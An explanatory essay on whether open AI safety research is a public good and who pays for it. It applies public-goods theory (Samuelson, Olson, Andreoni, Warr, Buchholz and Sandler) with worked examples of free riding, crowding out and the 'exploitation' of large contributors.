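# Who Pays for Open AI Safety Research, and Whether a Leading Actor Must Pay Most

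## Safety research as a public good

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Much of it is open, meaning that a company or university publishes a method, dataset or piece of software that anyone may use, including companies and governments that paid nothing towards it. Economists call this a public good, and they expect funders acting separately to pay for too little of it. One proposed remedy is for a dominant actor with enough at stake to pay most of the cost. Whether AI safety research needs such an actor depends in part on which of its products are public goods.

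*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, limits technical safety research to work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. It divides the field into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that research on how models work fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent.

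Safety research produces quite different kinds of output. In December 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published Constitutional AI, an alignment method (a way of making a model behave as its developers intend) that trains a model partly on feedback from another model instead of from people. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) cites it as improving on human feedback alone in helpfulness and harmlessness together. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives away Inspect, a software framework for running such tests. Developers also pay people to attack their models to find out what makes them misbehave (red-teaming), and often keep the results private. A developer may also install a safeguard in a single product, such as a filter that screens a chatbot's conversations for requests about weapons.

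### Four kinds of good

A good is non-rival if one party can use it without leaving less for others, as with a weather forecast but not a sandwich. A good is non-excludable if nobody can keep non-payers from using it. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of good, and AI safety work has examples of each.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: food, clothing; *a safeguard running in one product* | Club good: a theatre, a private club; *a red-teaming result that a company withholds* |
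| **Non-excludable** | Common good: fisheries, groundwater; *a public test that loses value as developers train on it* | Public good: national defence, weather forecasts; *a published alignment method, an open evaluation tool* |

Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, shows that Richard Musgrave was the first to join the two properties that define a public good, in 1969, and that the table dates from a book Musgrave co-wrote in 1973. Textbooks usually credit the definition to Paul Samuelson's mathematical treatment of 1954. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources (the table's "common goods") in 1977. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom lists knowledge among the public goods and treats both properties as matters of degree, which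 suits safety research better than a strict yes or no.

Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing framework, is close to a pure public good. The evaluation company Apollo Research announced in *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) that after a three-month trial it would retire its own framework, which it had used to run tens of thousands of samples, and build all new tests on Inspect. Apollo's use of Inspect did not limit anyone else's. It probably helped other users, because Apollo promised to contribute features and because tests are easier to exchange when everyone writes them in the same framework. The institute has continued to release such tools, most recently *Transect* (2026), which turns the long record of an AI agent's test run into a report that a reviewer can check.

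Constitutional AI fits the definition a little less well. Buchanan's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* strictly defines a pure public good as one that is equally available to every member of the community and costs nothing to provide to an additional user. Anyone can read the Constitutional AI paper, but only an organisation able to train a language model can apply it.

A withheld red-teaming result is a club good because a second person could read it at no loss to the company, but the company decides who reads it. A running safeguard filter is a private good because each conversation it checks uses computing power, and the developer can refuse the product to anyone. Other developers could copy the filter's design at no loss to the first, so the design is a club good if kept secret and a public good if published.

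The common-goods cell is open to dispute. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a study of the economics of AI testing, classes benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) as public goods because one group's use does not prevent another's. It also notes that tests need continual renewal as models improve. Chan and colleagues point out that scores also become biased when test questions get into training data. The text of a public benchmark is therefore non-rival, but use can reduce the benchmark's ability to measure anything, much as fishing can deplete a fishery. For a funder, this depletion matters more than the non-rivalry because it makes a benchmark a recurring expense.

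These classifications are not permanent. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) argues that a good's class depends on the institutions around it, and that a good which is public in one setting can be private or a club good in another. The difference between a club good and a public one may be small. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models, carries out private evaluations for AI developers. In December 2026 it also launched a public tracker of model hazards, which it funds itself and whose results anyone may reuse with attribution. Both kinds of work require much the same skills, but the tracker's results are a public good because Gray Swan chose to publish them.

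The term "public good" therefore fits open safety work, meaning research, tools, datasets and evaluations that people outside the paying organisation can use. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which proposes a scheme to finance safety research, goes too far in calling it a public good without qualification.

### Public knowledge from private inputs

Even where the result is free to all, the means of producing it are not. A researcher who works full time for one laboratory is unavailable to the others. Computing power is rival in the same way, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds this into a model of competing developers. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers (*i*), research that makes models more capable (*x*) and safety research (*s*), so that

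*i* + *x* + *s* = 1.

Chip time spent on safety research is unavailable for capability research or for serving customers. In Gan's illustrative baseline, safety receives 5 percent, capability research 50 percent and customers the remaining 45. The knowledge gained from safety research accumulates and lowers the danger from every later, stronger model. With the numbers Gan assumes, a year of safety research at the 5 percent level cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. Gan applies this to a single line of development. If the developer published its findings, rivals could get the same protection without spending the chip time again, to the extent that the methods carry over to their models.

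Access to the models is the input that outsiders most often lack. A developer that keeps its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) on its own computers can decide who studies them and on what terms, and each experiment on the model also uses computing power. *Position* (2025) proposes legally requiring developers of the most capable models to release small "analog" versions. Independent researchers could work freely on these, expecting their findings to transfer to the large models. The proposal would turn part of an excludable input into a public good, but somebody would still have to pay for the researchers' salaries and computing power.

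### Research and safety itself

Safety research is also distinct from safety itself, the absence of accidents and misuse. Chan and colleagues argue that safety is also a public good. Someone who has never used a chatbot still benefits when a chatbot refuses to help a would-be poisoner, and this benefit does not reduce anyone else's protection. This complicates the case of the product safeguard, because the filter is a private good but part of the protection it gives is public.

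AI safety depends on more than research. The Singapore Consensus states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It describes the science for addressing child sexual abuse material and fake nude images as comparatively mature, and identifies the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that users can remove. More research funding would do little about the first two. Safety can also improve without new research. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and Gan describes their commitments as safety controls and audits.

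Safety research and its use in products can have different funders. A foundation or a government can pay for a method and publish it, but the developer usually has to install it, run it and accept any loss of speed or customers. The developer may have little incentive to do so, since many of the harms fall on third parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this mismatch as a typical market failure. A donor could therefore pay for all the research in some area and still see no improvement in the products, so research spending is not a measure of safety.

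### The Oxford Martin paper

The idea that AI safety is a global public good, one whose benefits cross borders, goes back at least to a discussion of "friendly AI" by the research group AI Impacts (2016). It became common in diplomacy in 2024. That September, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. A report presented in Shanghai in July had used the phrase in its title. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, proposes that the world manage transformative AI itself, and not only its safety, as a global public good.

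In March 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and its partners published the fullest examination of AI safety as a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier statements defined the good differently, and it distinguished three layers.

At the technical level, they place the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, which they compare to clean air, along with open testing tools and safety protocols. Unlike clean air, these are made by people and need maintenance. The knowledge level consists of scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it. They leave open whether this knowledge is itself a public good or a means of producing one, as medical knowledge is a means to public health. They also observe that the expertise to apply it is concentrated in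 a few institutions and regions. The institutional level consists of governance frameworks, good practice and procedures for responding to incidents. One country can adopt another's procedure without using it up, but the specialists who make it work are rival and, for a time, excludable.

The technical layer is too broad for questions of funding. It includes both safe systems and the tools for making them safe, although a state may pay for a tool while a company pays for its use. The paper's distinction between a "core" good and the resources that help to supply it is more useful here.

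Their main warning is that some safety measures also make AI more capable, or need advanced capabilities to work, which they call the "safety-capability paradox." They regard tools for detecting harmful content, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms as fairly separable from capability. Their entangled examples include technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for overseeing systems too complex for people to check unaided. They put evaluation frameworks in both groups, depending on how much AI reasoning the frameworks require. They also cite interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as an example of entanglement in one passage and of work that researchers can credibly separate in another. Constitutional AI looks entangled too, because it improves helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

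A developer has more reason to fund a safety method that also improves its product, but also more reason to keep that method secret. Governments may likewise hesitate to share work that could strengthen a rival state. The entanglement of safety and capability work also makes safety spending hard to count, because a company can present capability work as safety work, a practice Blomquist and colleagues discuss as "safety-washing".

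### Leading actors and disproportionate cost

Blomquist and colleagues object on political grounds to framing safety as a public good. If safety is seen as benefiting everyone, it may also come to be seen as everyone's responsibility, and the developers and states with the most power over AI may feel less pressure to act. The objection assumes that these actors should bear more of the burden than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) names governments and philanthropists as possible supporters of the research that companies leave undone, so either could be the leading actor, as could the companies themselves.

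The largest developer controls models, chips and specialist staff, and can use the results in its own products. The largest state can raise taxes, and has a population to protect and an economy that depends on AI working properly. The largest donor may have no product to improve and no more to fear from an accident than anyone else, and gives because of its values. The largest actor in any of these groups does not necessarily pay the most. The British government, rather than the American or Chinese government, produced the tool Inspect, though one tool is weak evidence about states in general.

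"Disproportionate cost" also has two senses. An actor's cost is disproportionate to its benefit if its share of the total cost exceeds its share of the total benefit, and disproportionate to its resources if its share of the total cost exceeds its share of the group's resources. Suppose the largest developer has 50 percent of all developers' combined revenue, receives 70 percent of the benefit from some piece of research, and pays 60 percent of the cost. Its cost is then disproportionate to its resources but not to its benefit.

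A donor's benefit, *b*, is hard to measure. If it includes only the donor's personal safety, *b* is close to zero and almost any large grant is disproportionate. But if *b* is the donor's willingness to pay, meaning the most they would give for one more unit of research, it also includes the value they place on other people's safety, and the same grant may be no more than proportionate.

Does the economics of public goods imply that one actor must pay most of the cost, or can many moderate contributions work as well? When a leading actor does pay, is the reason its size or its willingness to pay, and does that depend on the kind of safety work? How much would developers fund anyway for commercial reasons? Who paid for comparable goods in defence, medicine and open-source software? Who is paying for open safety work in 2025 and 2026, how large is the shortfall, and how could the funders divide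 it?

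## Why separate funders pay for too little

A funder deciding alone how much research to buy weighs the price against its own benefit. Open research also benefits others, but the funder does not count their gain, so it buys too little. This is called underprovision, which means that supply is below the level at which one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to everyone combined.

### Separate decisions and the efficient amount

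Another sandwich is worth making if some one person values it at more than its cost. A published safety method serves all its users at once, and its value to the group is the sum of its values to each of them. Let *G* be the total amount of research, whoever pays for it, and let a unit cost *c*. Let *MB*ᵢ(*G*) be the marginal benefit to actor *i*, measured by its willingness to pay. For a group of *n* actors, the efficient amount is the *G* at which

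*MB*₁(*G*) + *MB*₂(*G*) + … + *MB*ₙ(*G*) = *c*.

This is the Samuelson condition, after Samuelson's 1954 paper. He traced the theory behind it to earlier Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers, and argued that neither decentralised markets nor voting would reach the efficient amount.

An actor who decides separately instead stops where its own benefit from one more unit of research equals the unit's cost, *MB*ᵢ(*G*) = *c*. Because that unit would also benefit everyone else, the sum of the benefits is still above the cost. The group would therefore gain from more research that no member has a reason to buy.

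Suppose three actors, A, B and C, each value the total amount of research, *G*, at *v*·ln *G*, and a unit of research costs 1. Each actor could be a developer, a state or a donor. *v* measures how much the research matters to the actor, and is 60 for A, 25 for B and 15 for C. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of research is worth the same amount to an actor, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. The marginal benefit is *v*/*G*.

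A buys research until 60/*G* = 1, which gives *G* = 60. B would have bought 25 units if nobody else had bought any. Once A has bought 60, though, another unit is worth only 25/60, or about 0.42, to B and 0.25 to C. Both values are below the price of 1, so B and C buy nothing and free ride on A. Yet the next unit would be worth 100/60, or about 1.67, to the three together. The efficient amount is 100 units, where 100/*G* = 1.

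A gift from B would not raise *G*. If B gave 20 units, A would need to buy only 40 to reach its preferred total of 60. This is complete crowding out, and it also happens with a gift from an outside donor if A can observe the gift and respond to it.

If the same total value is divided equally among ten actors, each has *v* = 10 and stops buying when 10/*G* = 1. The group therefore buys 10 units in total, however the actors split them. The efficient amount is still 100, because the actors' benefits from one more unit still add up to 100/*G*.

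| | A, B and C (*v* = 60, 25, 15) | Ten equal actors (*v* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Research under separate decisions | 60 | 10 |
| Efficient amount | 100 | 100 |
| Value to the group of the missing research | 51 | 230 |
| Cost of the missing research | 40 | 90 |
| Net loss to the group | 11 | 140 |

A dominant beneficiary therefore narrows the gap considerably but does not close it, because A still ignores the 40 percent of the benefit that goes to B and C. The exact figures depend on the use of a logarithm, and the example leaves out the effect of wealth on giving, which can turn smaller actors into contributors.

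### Why the actors do not simply agree

One might expect the three actors to negotiate if together they would gain from 100 units. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) states that for the result to be efficient, each member's share of the cost of additional units must equal its share of the additional benefit. Under that rule, A pays 0.60 per unit, B pays 0.25 and C pays 0.15, and all three want exactly 100 units.

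But B and C already get 60 units without paying. Moving from 60 to 100 units is worth 25·ln(100/60), or about 12.8, to B and about 7.7 to C. Their proportional bills would be 25 and 15, so both would refuse. Together they would pay at most about 20.4, which leaves A with at least 79.6 of the total cost of 100. A would still gain if it paid that minimum, since the extra 40 units are worth about 30.7 to A and would cost it 19.6 more than it already pays. So in this example, any efficient agreement that all three prefer to separate funding has A paying about 80 percent or more of the cost for 60 percent of the benefit.

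A could try to get better terms by threatening to cut its own spending. Olson doubted that such threats work, because the largest beneficiary loses most from carrying them out. Also, no one can observe *v* directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that people whose payments depend on how much they value a good have a reason to understate that value.

The ten equal actors, by contrast, could all accept equal shares. If each paid 10, the total would rise from 10 to 100 and all of them would be better off. But each would still gain by breaking the agreement, because an actor who stops paying while the other nine continue saves 10 and loses only about 1.1 in benefit.

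### Does a larger group do worse?

Olson, an American economist, made group size central to his theory. He wrote *F*ᵢ for the fraction of the group's benefit that goes to member *i*. A member acting independently buys more of the good only while *F*ᵢ times the group's marginal benefit covers the marginal cost. Once the member with the largest *F*ᵢ has bought the amount it wants, no member has a reason to buy more. In the worked example, A's fraction is 0.6 and the group gets 60 percent of the efficient amount. With the ten equal actors, each fraction is 0.1 and the group gets 10 percent.

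Adding members usually makes each member's fraction of the benefit smaller, so Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." He expected groups with very unequal members to do somewhat better, but he also expected them to show what he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He said he meant no moral judgment by the word.

Separate funding of an all-or-nothing good depends on whether any single member will pay the full cost. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building, but neither would build it alone. If Bob valued it at 160, he would pay for it himself, and the two would be what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. This may matter for research,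 where the first results can be expensive because somebody has to set up a laboratory or buy a computing cluster to get them.

Olson concludes both that a larger group supplies less of the good and that it falls further short of the efficient amount. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) reject the first claim for goods whose cost does not depend on how many people use them.

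They begin with a case where Olson is right. A university department needs one shared computer terminal for every two members, and a terminal costs $500. In a department of 10, buying one terminal raises the buyer's access by a tenth, so the purchase is worthwhile only if the buyer values full access at more than $5,000. In a department of 100, it raises access by a hundredth, so the buyer would have to value full access at more than $50,000. Terminals are rival, so more users dilute the benefit.

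Oliver and Marwell had to buy a compiler for their own research, and they put it where anyone on the computer could use it because other users cost them nothing. Adding members to a group that shares a good like this does no harm and may bring in someone willing to pay. Suppose one person in 100 has both the interest and the money to connect a computer centre to an international network. A centre with 10 users then has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person. With 100 users the chance is about 63 percent, and with 1,000 it is almost 100 percent.

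The worked example illustrates the same two-part distinction. If ten actors with *v* = 10 join A, B and C, A still buys 60 units, so the original members lose nothing, but the efficient amount rises from 100 to 200. This supports Olson's claim about the shortfall but not his claim about the amount supplied. If one of the newcomers had *v* = 80, supply would rise to 80. Supply was low among the ten equal actors because the benefit was divided into small pieces, not because there were ten of them.

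Oliver and Marwell also found that a larger group may need fewer contributors. In their example, a software package costs $125 and its users would give $5 on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, 25 people are needed to buy it. If willingness to give is moderately skewed, the most generous 15 people can cover the cost in a group of 100, the top 9 in a group of 1,000 and the top 7 in a group of 10,000. These figures only show how many people *could* cover the cost, because Oliver and Marwell assume that each person has a fixed amount to give and leave out the temptation for the seven to wait for one another.

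A published alignment method is like the compiler, because discovering it costs the same however many people read it. A public benchmark is more like the terminals, because it loses value with use. Olson's pessimism about large groups therefore applies to some open safety work, but not to most published knowledge.

*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) raises a further objection. In its model, several groups compete for a prize, and each additional unit of effort costs a member more than the last. The same total effort therefore costs less when it is spread across more people. If the marginal cost of effort rises at least in proportion to effort, as when total cost is quadratic, the larger group is more likely to win even when its members must divide the prize. If marginal cost rises more slowly, the larger group keeps its advantage when enough of the prize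 is public.

Safety research has no opposing group to defeat in this sense, so the result does not carry over directly. The point about rising costs still applies to contributions of time. A volunteer gives up more for the tenth hour in a day than for the first, and this spreads the work over many people. Esteban and Ray think costs are less likely to rise this way when rich groups contribute money, which is the more relevant case for a large company or foundation.

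### Reasons to give more

The example so far assumes that each actor cares only about its own benefit from the research. An actor that also valued the benefit to others would buy more. If A counted half of what B and C gain, its effective *v* would be 80 and it would buy 80 units. If A counted all of their gain, it would buy the efficient 100 units by itself.

People who care about others can still free ride, because someone who wants only that the research gets done is just as happy if somebody else pays. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that if donors to charity think this way, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. Real charities have many donors, so he concluded that the model had little predictive power and that people must have other motives for giving.

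Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, added the "warm glow", the satisfaction donors get from their own gift rather than from the total. Social pressure and guilt can have a similar effect. Suppose A gets an extra benefit of 12·ln *g* from its own gift *g*. Acting alone, A now gives 72 instead of 60. If an outside donor adds 20, A cuts its gift to about 56, and the total rises to about 76. Without the warm glow, the 20 would have added nothing to the total. Andreoni concludes that, in general, crowding out will be incomplete, and that moving money from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones will increase the total.

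The evidence supports at least his claim that crowding out is incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies of American public radio found that a dollar of government money reduced private contributions by only 12 to 19 cents. In a field experiment during a radio fundraising campaign, callers pledged more after hearing about another donor's large gift. But radio listeners probably do not follow a station's budget closely. A foundation that reviews a whole research field before each grant may well react more strongly to other funders.

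A self-interested actor has a reputational reason to contribute when others can see who has paid. A group's organisers can also offer private rewards to those who contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives as examples the outdoor activities of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, and the cheap insurance that early trade unions offered their members.

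Repeated dealings can make contributing worthwhile even without such rewards. Suppose the ten equal actors decide every year, and each pays 10 as long as all the others do. An actor who stops gains about 9 that year. If the agreement then collapses, it loses about 14 in every later year, so anyone who cares much about next year will keep paying. But this works only if the others notice that someone has stopped, which is easier in a small group. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. Because of safety-washing, even a handful of developers may struggle to hold each other to a promise.

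Repetition is also less effective when one actor dominates. If B had agreed to pay its proportional share of 25, it would be better off if the agreement collapsed, because A would go back to buying 60 units and B would get them free. Fear of a collapse can keep B paying only if its payment is below 12.8.

### Contributions in experiments

Economists have tested the basic prediction many times in the lab. In a typical public-goods game, ten students receive €10 each and secretly decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all ten. If everybody puts in everything, each student leaves with €20. If nine put in everything and one keeps the €10, that student leaves with €28. Each euro in the pot returns only 20 cents to its contributor, so a purely self-interested student gives nothing. If all ten are purely self-interested, each leaves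 with €10.

Real groups fall in between, with total contributions typically at 40 to 60 percent of the social optimum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, which draws on a 1995 survey by John Ledyard. In the game above, that would leave the students with €14 to €16 each on average. Some people give nothing, some give everything, and others give part of what they have. Contributions fall when the same group plays repeatedly, though never to zero, and rise when players talk face to face.

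One explanation for the decline is that players learn how the game works. Another is that many people are conditional co-operators, who give as long as others do and cut back when they see free riding. The second explanation has experimental support. It also implies that early contributors matter more than they do in the simple model, because a visible gift may attract other gifts instead of replacing them.

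Contrary to Olson's prediction, larger groups contributed more in some experiments. But the standard game gives every player the same money and the same return from the pot, so it tests the case of the ten equal actors. It provides much less evidence about what B and C do when they can see that A will pay anyway.

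## Whether size or willingness to pay decides who contributes

In the example of A, B and C, A pays for all the research because it values research most. Olson calls such a member the "largest", but it need not be the richest, since a poorer developer, state or donor may value open safety work more than a richer one does.

### Olson's condition for a privileged group

Let *V* be the value of a good to the whole group and *C* its total cost. According to Olson, a group is privileged if at least one member's fraction of the benefit, *F*ᵢ, is large enough that

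*F*ᵢ > *C*/*V*.

Olson gives the example of property owners who want a tax rebate. Suppose their property is worth $100 million, and a successful lobbying campaign would save them 1 percent of that, or $1 million. Someone who owns 40 percent of the property would save $400,000, so they would pay for the whole campaign if it cost less than that. If a thousand people owned equal shares, each would save $1,000, and none of them would pay for the campaign alone unless it cost less than $1,000.

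Olson claimed only a "presumption" that a privileged group will get the good. If several members could each afford it, they may all wait for another to pay, though he doubted that they would keep making this mistake. He called a group "intermediate" if no member would pay alone but the members are few enough to notice who contributes. Such a group may get the good, but only with some co-ordination. In a "latent" group, nobody notices whether any one member pays, so members will pay only if they are coerced or privately rewarded. The few frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, would form a privileged or an intermediate group, while the users of AI are a latent group.

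The property example also shows why people confuse wealth with benefit. A rebate proportional to property value gives the richest owner the largest benefit, so the example cannot separate the two. Olson defined a member's size as the extent to which the member benefits. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, similarly attributes the burden to the party with the highest absolute demand for the good. But when Olson applied the idea to international organisations, he wrote of large countries, and later researchers measured size by national income. *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2016) describes the standard version of the claim as the rich carrying the burden for the poor. That claim differs from one based on Olson's definition of size and is easier to refute.

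### Wealth, preferences and costs

Buchholz and Sandler model actors that each divide their income between private consumption and a public good, taking the others' contributions as given. In this model, "size" covers three reasons an actor may contribute more than others: it is richer, it has a stronger preference for the good, or it can produce the good more cheaply. A private side benefit, such as a safety method that also improves a developer's product, works like a stronger preference.

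Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, define an actor's dropout value as the total supply at which the actor stops contributing. The actor contributes if the total is below this value and free rides otherwise. More wealth, a stronger preference for the public good, or a lower cost of contributing raises the dropout value.

Buchholz and Sandler first vary one factor at a time. When three actors have identical preferences and incomes of 1, 2 and 3, they contribute 0, 1/3 and 4/3. The richest has half of the income and pays 80 percent of the cost, as the standard version of Olson's claim predicts. When all three have an income of 1 but preferences of increasing strength, they contribute 0, 1/5 and 2/5. Buchholz and Sandler then vary both factors, giving the poorest actor the strongest preference and the richest the weakest. In this case the poorest pays 2/5, the middle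 actor 1/5 and the richest nothing.

Buchholz and Sandler also cite Sweden, Denmark and Norway, which give a larger share of their national income in foreign aid than the United States does. They attribute this to a sense of moral obligation. They attribute Germany's climate policy, including about €24 billion in renewable-energy subsidies in 2015, partly to the strength of its Green Party. The German explanation is better supported, because votes for a party are evidence of a preference apart from the spending. If the only evidence that Scandinavians care more about aid is that they give more, the explanation is circular. Explaining a donor's large grants by the donor's strong values raises the same problem.

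### A rich actor that cares less

Suppose three actors have wealth of 100, 40 and 20, and a unit of research costs 1. Actor *i* keeps *x* for private use and has utility

*x*^(1−*a*) · *G*^*a*,

where *G* is again the total amount of research. The parameter *a* measures the strength of the actor's preference for research. It also equals the fraction of its wealth that the actor would spend on research if nobody else bought any. Unlike the earlier example with logarithms, this one allows wealth to affect giving.

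The actor's willingness to pay for one more unit of research is

[*a*/(1−*a*)] · *x*/*G*.

Willingness to pay thus depends on both preference, through *a*, and wealth, through *x*. An actor buys research until its willingness to pay falls to the price of 1, so a contributor ends up with *x* = *G*(1−*a*)/*a*. Setting *x* equal to the actor's full wealth gives its dropout value, which is its wealth times *a*/(1−*a*).

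If all three have *a* = 0.5, their dropout values are 100, 40 and 20. The richest actor buys 50 units and keeps 50. The 50 units bought exceed the other two dropout values, so the others buy nothing. The efficient amount is 80. The richest actor pays the entire cost, which is disproportionate both to its 62.5 percent share of the wealth and to the share of the benefit it receives from one more unit, about 45 percent.

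Now let the richest actor have *a* = 0.2 while the other two still have 0.5. Its dropout value falls from 100 to 25. If the richest and middle actors both contribute, they keep 4*G* and *G* for themselves. Their combined wealth is 140, so

4*G* + *G* + *G* = 140,

which gives *G* ≈ 23.3. The richest actor pays about 6.7 and the middle actor about 16.7. The poorest has a dropout value of 20 and pays nothing.

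The middle actor has a quarter of the wealth, gets about 35 percent of the benefit from one more unit, and pays about 71 percent of the cost. In Olson's terms, the unwilling are exploiting the willing. The table shows the results for other values of the richest actor's *a*. The poorest actor pays nothing in any of them.

| Richest actor's *a* | Richest pays | Middle actor pays | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|
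| 1/6 or less | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| 0.235 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 0.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 | 32.3 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The richest actor has two and a half times the middle actor's wealth, so it can have a much weaker preference and still pay more. The two pay equal amounts when the richest actor's *a* is about 0.235. Below that, the middle actor pays more.

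The example also counts against Olson's own version of the claim, which measures an actor's size by how much it would buy alone. At *a* = 0.2, the richest and middle actors would each buy 20 units alone, so they are equally large by this measure, but the middle actor pays two and a half times as much. At *a* = 0.21, the richest actor would buy 21 units alone and the middle actor 20, but the richest actor pays only 8.6 while the middle actor pays 15.7.

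This happens because the actors respond differently to free research. If somebody else supplied 20 units, the richest actor would be willing to pay 1.25 for another unit and the middle actor would be willing to pay 2. Buying those 20 units would have taken half of the middle actor's wealth but only a fifth of the richest actor's, so getting them free spares the middle actor a greater sacrifice and gives it more reason to spend on further research. Olson noted in a footnote that such income effects could shift part of the burden from the largest member to the others, but he did not show that they could reverse the order of the payments.

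A rich actor may also gain by appearing reluctant to pay. Suppose its true *a* is 0.3, but it convinces the middle actor that it will never pay more than 6.7. The middle actor then pays 16.7 instead of 7.7, and the richest actor is better off despite the smaller total. If its true *a* is 0.5, the same bluff makes it worse off, because it loses more than half of the research it wants. The bluff is therefore more believable from an actor that really is lukewarm about the research.

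### When one actor can do the work more cheaply

In the earlier case where all three actors have *a* = 0.5, the richest pays for everything. If the middle actor finds a way to produce research at half the cost, its dropout value doubles to 80 and it starts to contribute. It spends 10 and produces 20 units, while the richest actor cuts its spending from 50 to 40. Total research rises from 50 to 60.

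The richest and poorest actors both gain, but the middle actor loses. The amount it has for private use falls from 40 to 30 while research rises from 50 to 60 units, so its utility falls from about 44.7 to 42.4. Cornes and Hartley show more generally that when one contributor's costs fall, everyone else is better off, but that contributor may be worse off. Buchholz and Sandler call this the "curse of being more productive."

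A government or university that is good at safety research might therefore have a reason not to get better, since others would then leave more of the work to it. Buchholz and Sandler see a similar pattern in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Rich countries could replace the harmful chemicals more easily, and the treaty required them to make larger cuts and pay into a fund for other countries.

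The richest actor can also gain by giving money to a cheaper producer. If it gives 10 to the middle actor with no conditions, total research rises from 60 to about 63.3. Both actors end up with more research and more private consumption, and the poorest actor gains too. Cornes and Hartley prove that any such transfer from a high-cost contributor to a low-cost one benefits everyone, as long as both continue to contribute.

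### Moving wealth between contributors

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proves that when contributors have the same costs, moving income from one to another leaves total provision unchanged, even if the recipient wants the good much more. Economists call this neutrality.

When the richest actor has *a* = 0.2, it pays 6.7 and the middle actor pays 16.7. If 10 moves from the middle actor to the richest, the richest actor raises its payment by exactly 10, to 16.7, and the middle actor cuts its own by 10, to 6.7. The total is still 23.3, and each actor keeps as much for private use as before. The richest actor is now the main funder, though their preferences have not changed.

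The proof is short. Each contributor's private consumption depends only on *G*, as in the formula *x* = *G*(1−*a*)/*a*. Write it as *f*ᵢ(*G*), and let *W* be the contributors' combined wealth. Whatever they do not keep, they spend on research, so

*W* − *G* = *f*₁(*G*) + *f*₂(*G*) + … , with one term for each contributor.

Wealth enters this equation only as the total *W*, so dividing *W* differently among the contributors cannot change the *G* that solves it. Since *G* is the same, so is everyone's private consumption.

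Warr's proof requires that everyone affected by the transfer already contributes and that nobody loses more than they were giving. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extends the result and studies what happens outside these limits. It shows that, under weak assumptions, the model has exactly one equilibrium and so determines who contributes. Small transfers among contributors leave total contributions unchanged, while larger ones change the total by changing who contributes.

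If 10 moves from the richest actor to the middle one, for instance, the richest stops contributing, but this recovers only the 6.7 it was paying. The middle actor now has 50 and buys 25 units alone, so the total rises from 23.3 to 25.

Transfers that involve a non-contributor also change the total. The survey *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) covers the later work on such cases. When all three actors have *a* = 0.5 and only the richest contributes, moving 10 from the poorest to the richest raises the total from 50 to 55. Dividing their combined wealth of 160 equally lowers the total to 40, because each then pays 13.3. If preferences are the same, concentrated wealth can produce more research than equally divided wealth.

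Non-contributors may even benefit from giving money to the richest actor. Suppose ten actors each have wealth of 40 and one has 100, all with *a* = 0.5. The richest buys 50 units of research and the others buy none. If each of the ten gives 1 to the richest, the richest spends half of the extra 10 on research, and the total rises to 55. Each of the ten gives up 1 and gains 5 units of research, which it values at nearly 4. Faias and colleagues attribute the general result to Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. They add that the transfers need collective action, because each of the ten would rather let the other nine give.

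If a government taxes a contributor and spends the money on research, total funding stays the same, as it does after a neutral transfer. If the richest actor is contributing 50 and the government taxes it 10, it cuts its own contribution by 10 and the total does not change. If the government instead takes the 10 from the middle actor, which was contributing nothing, the total rises to 55. A tax therefore adds most when it falls on actors that would otherwise free ride.

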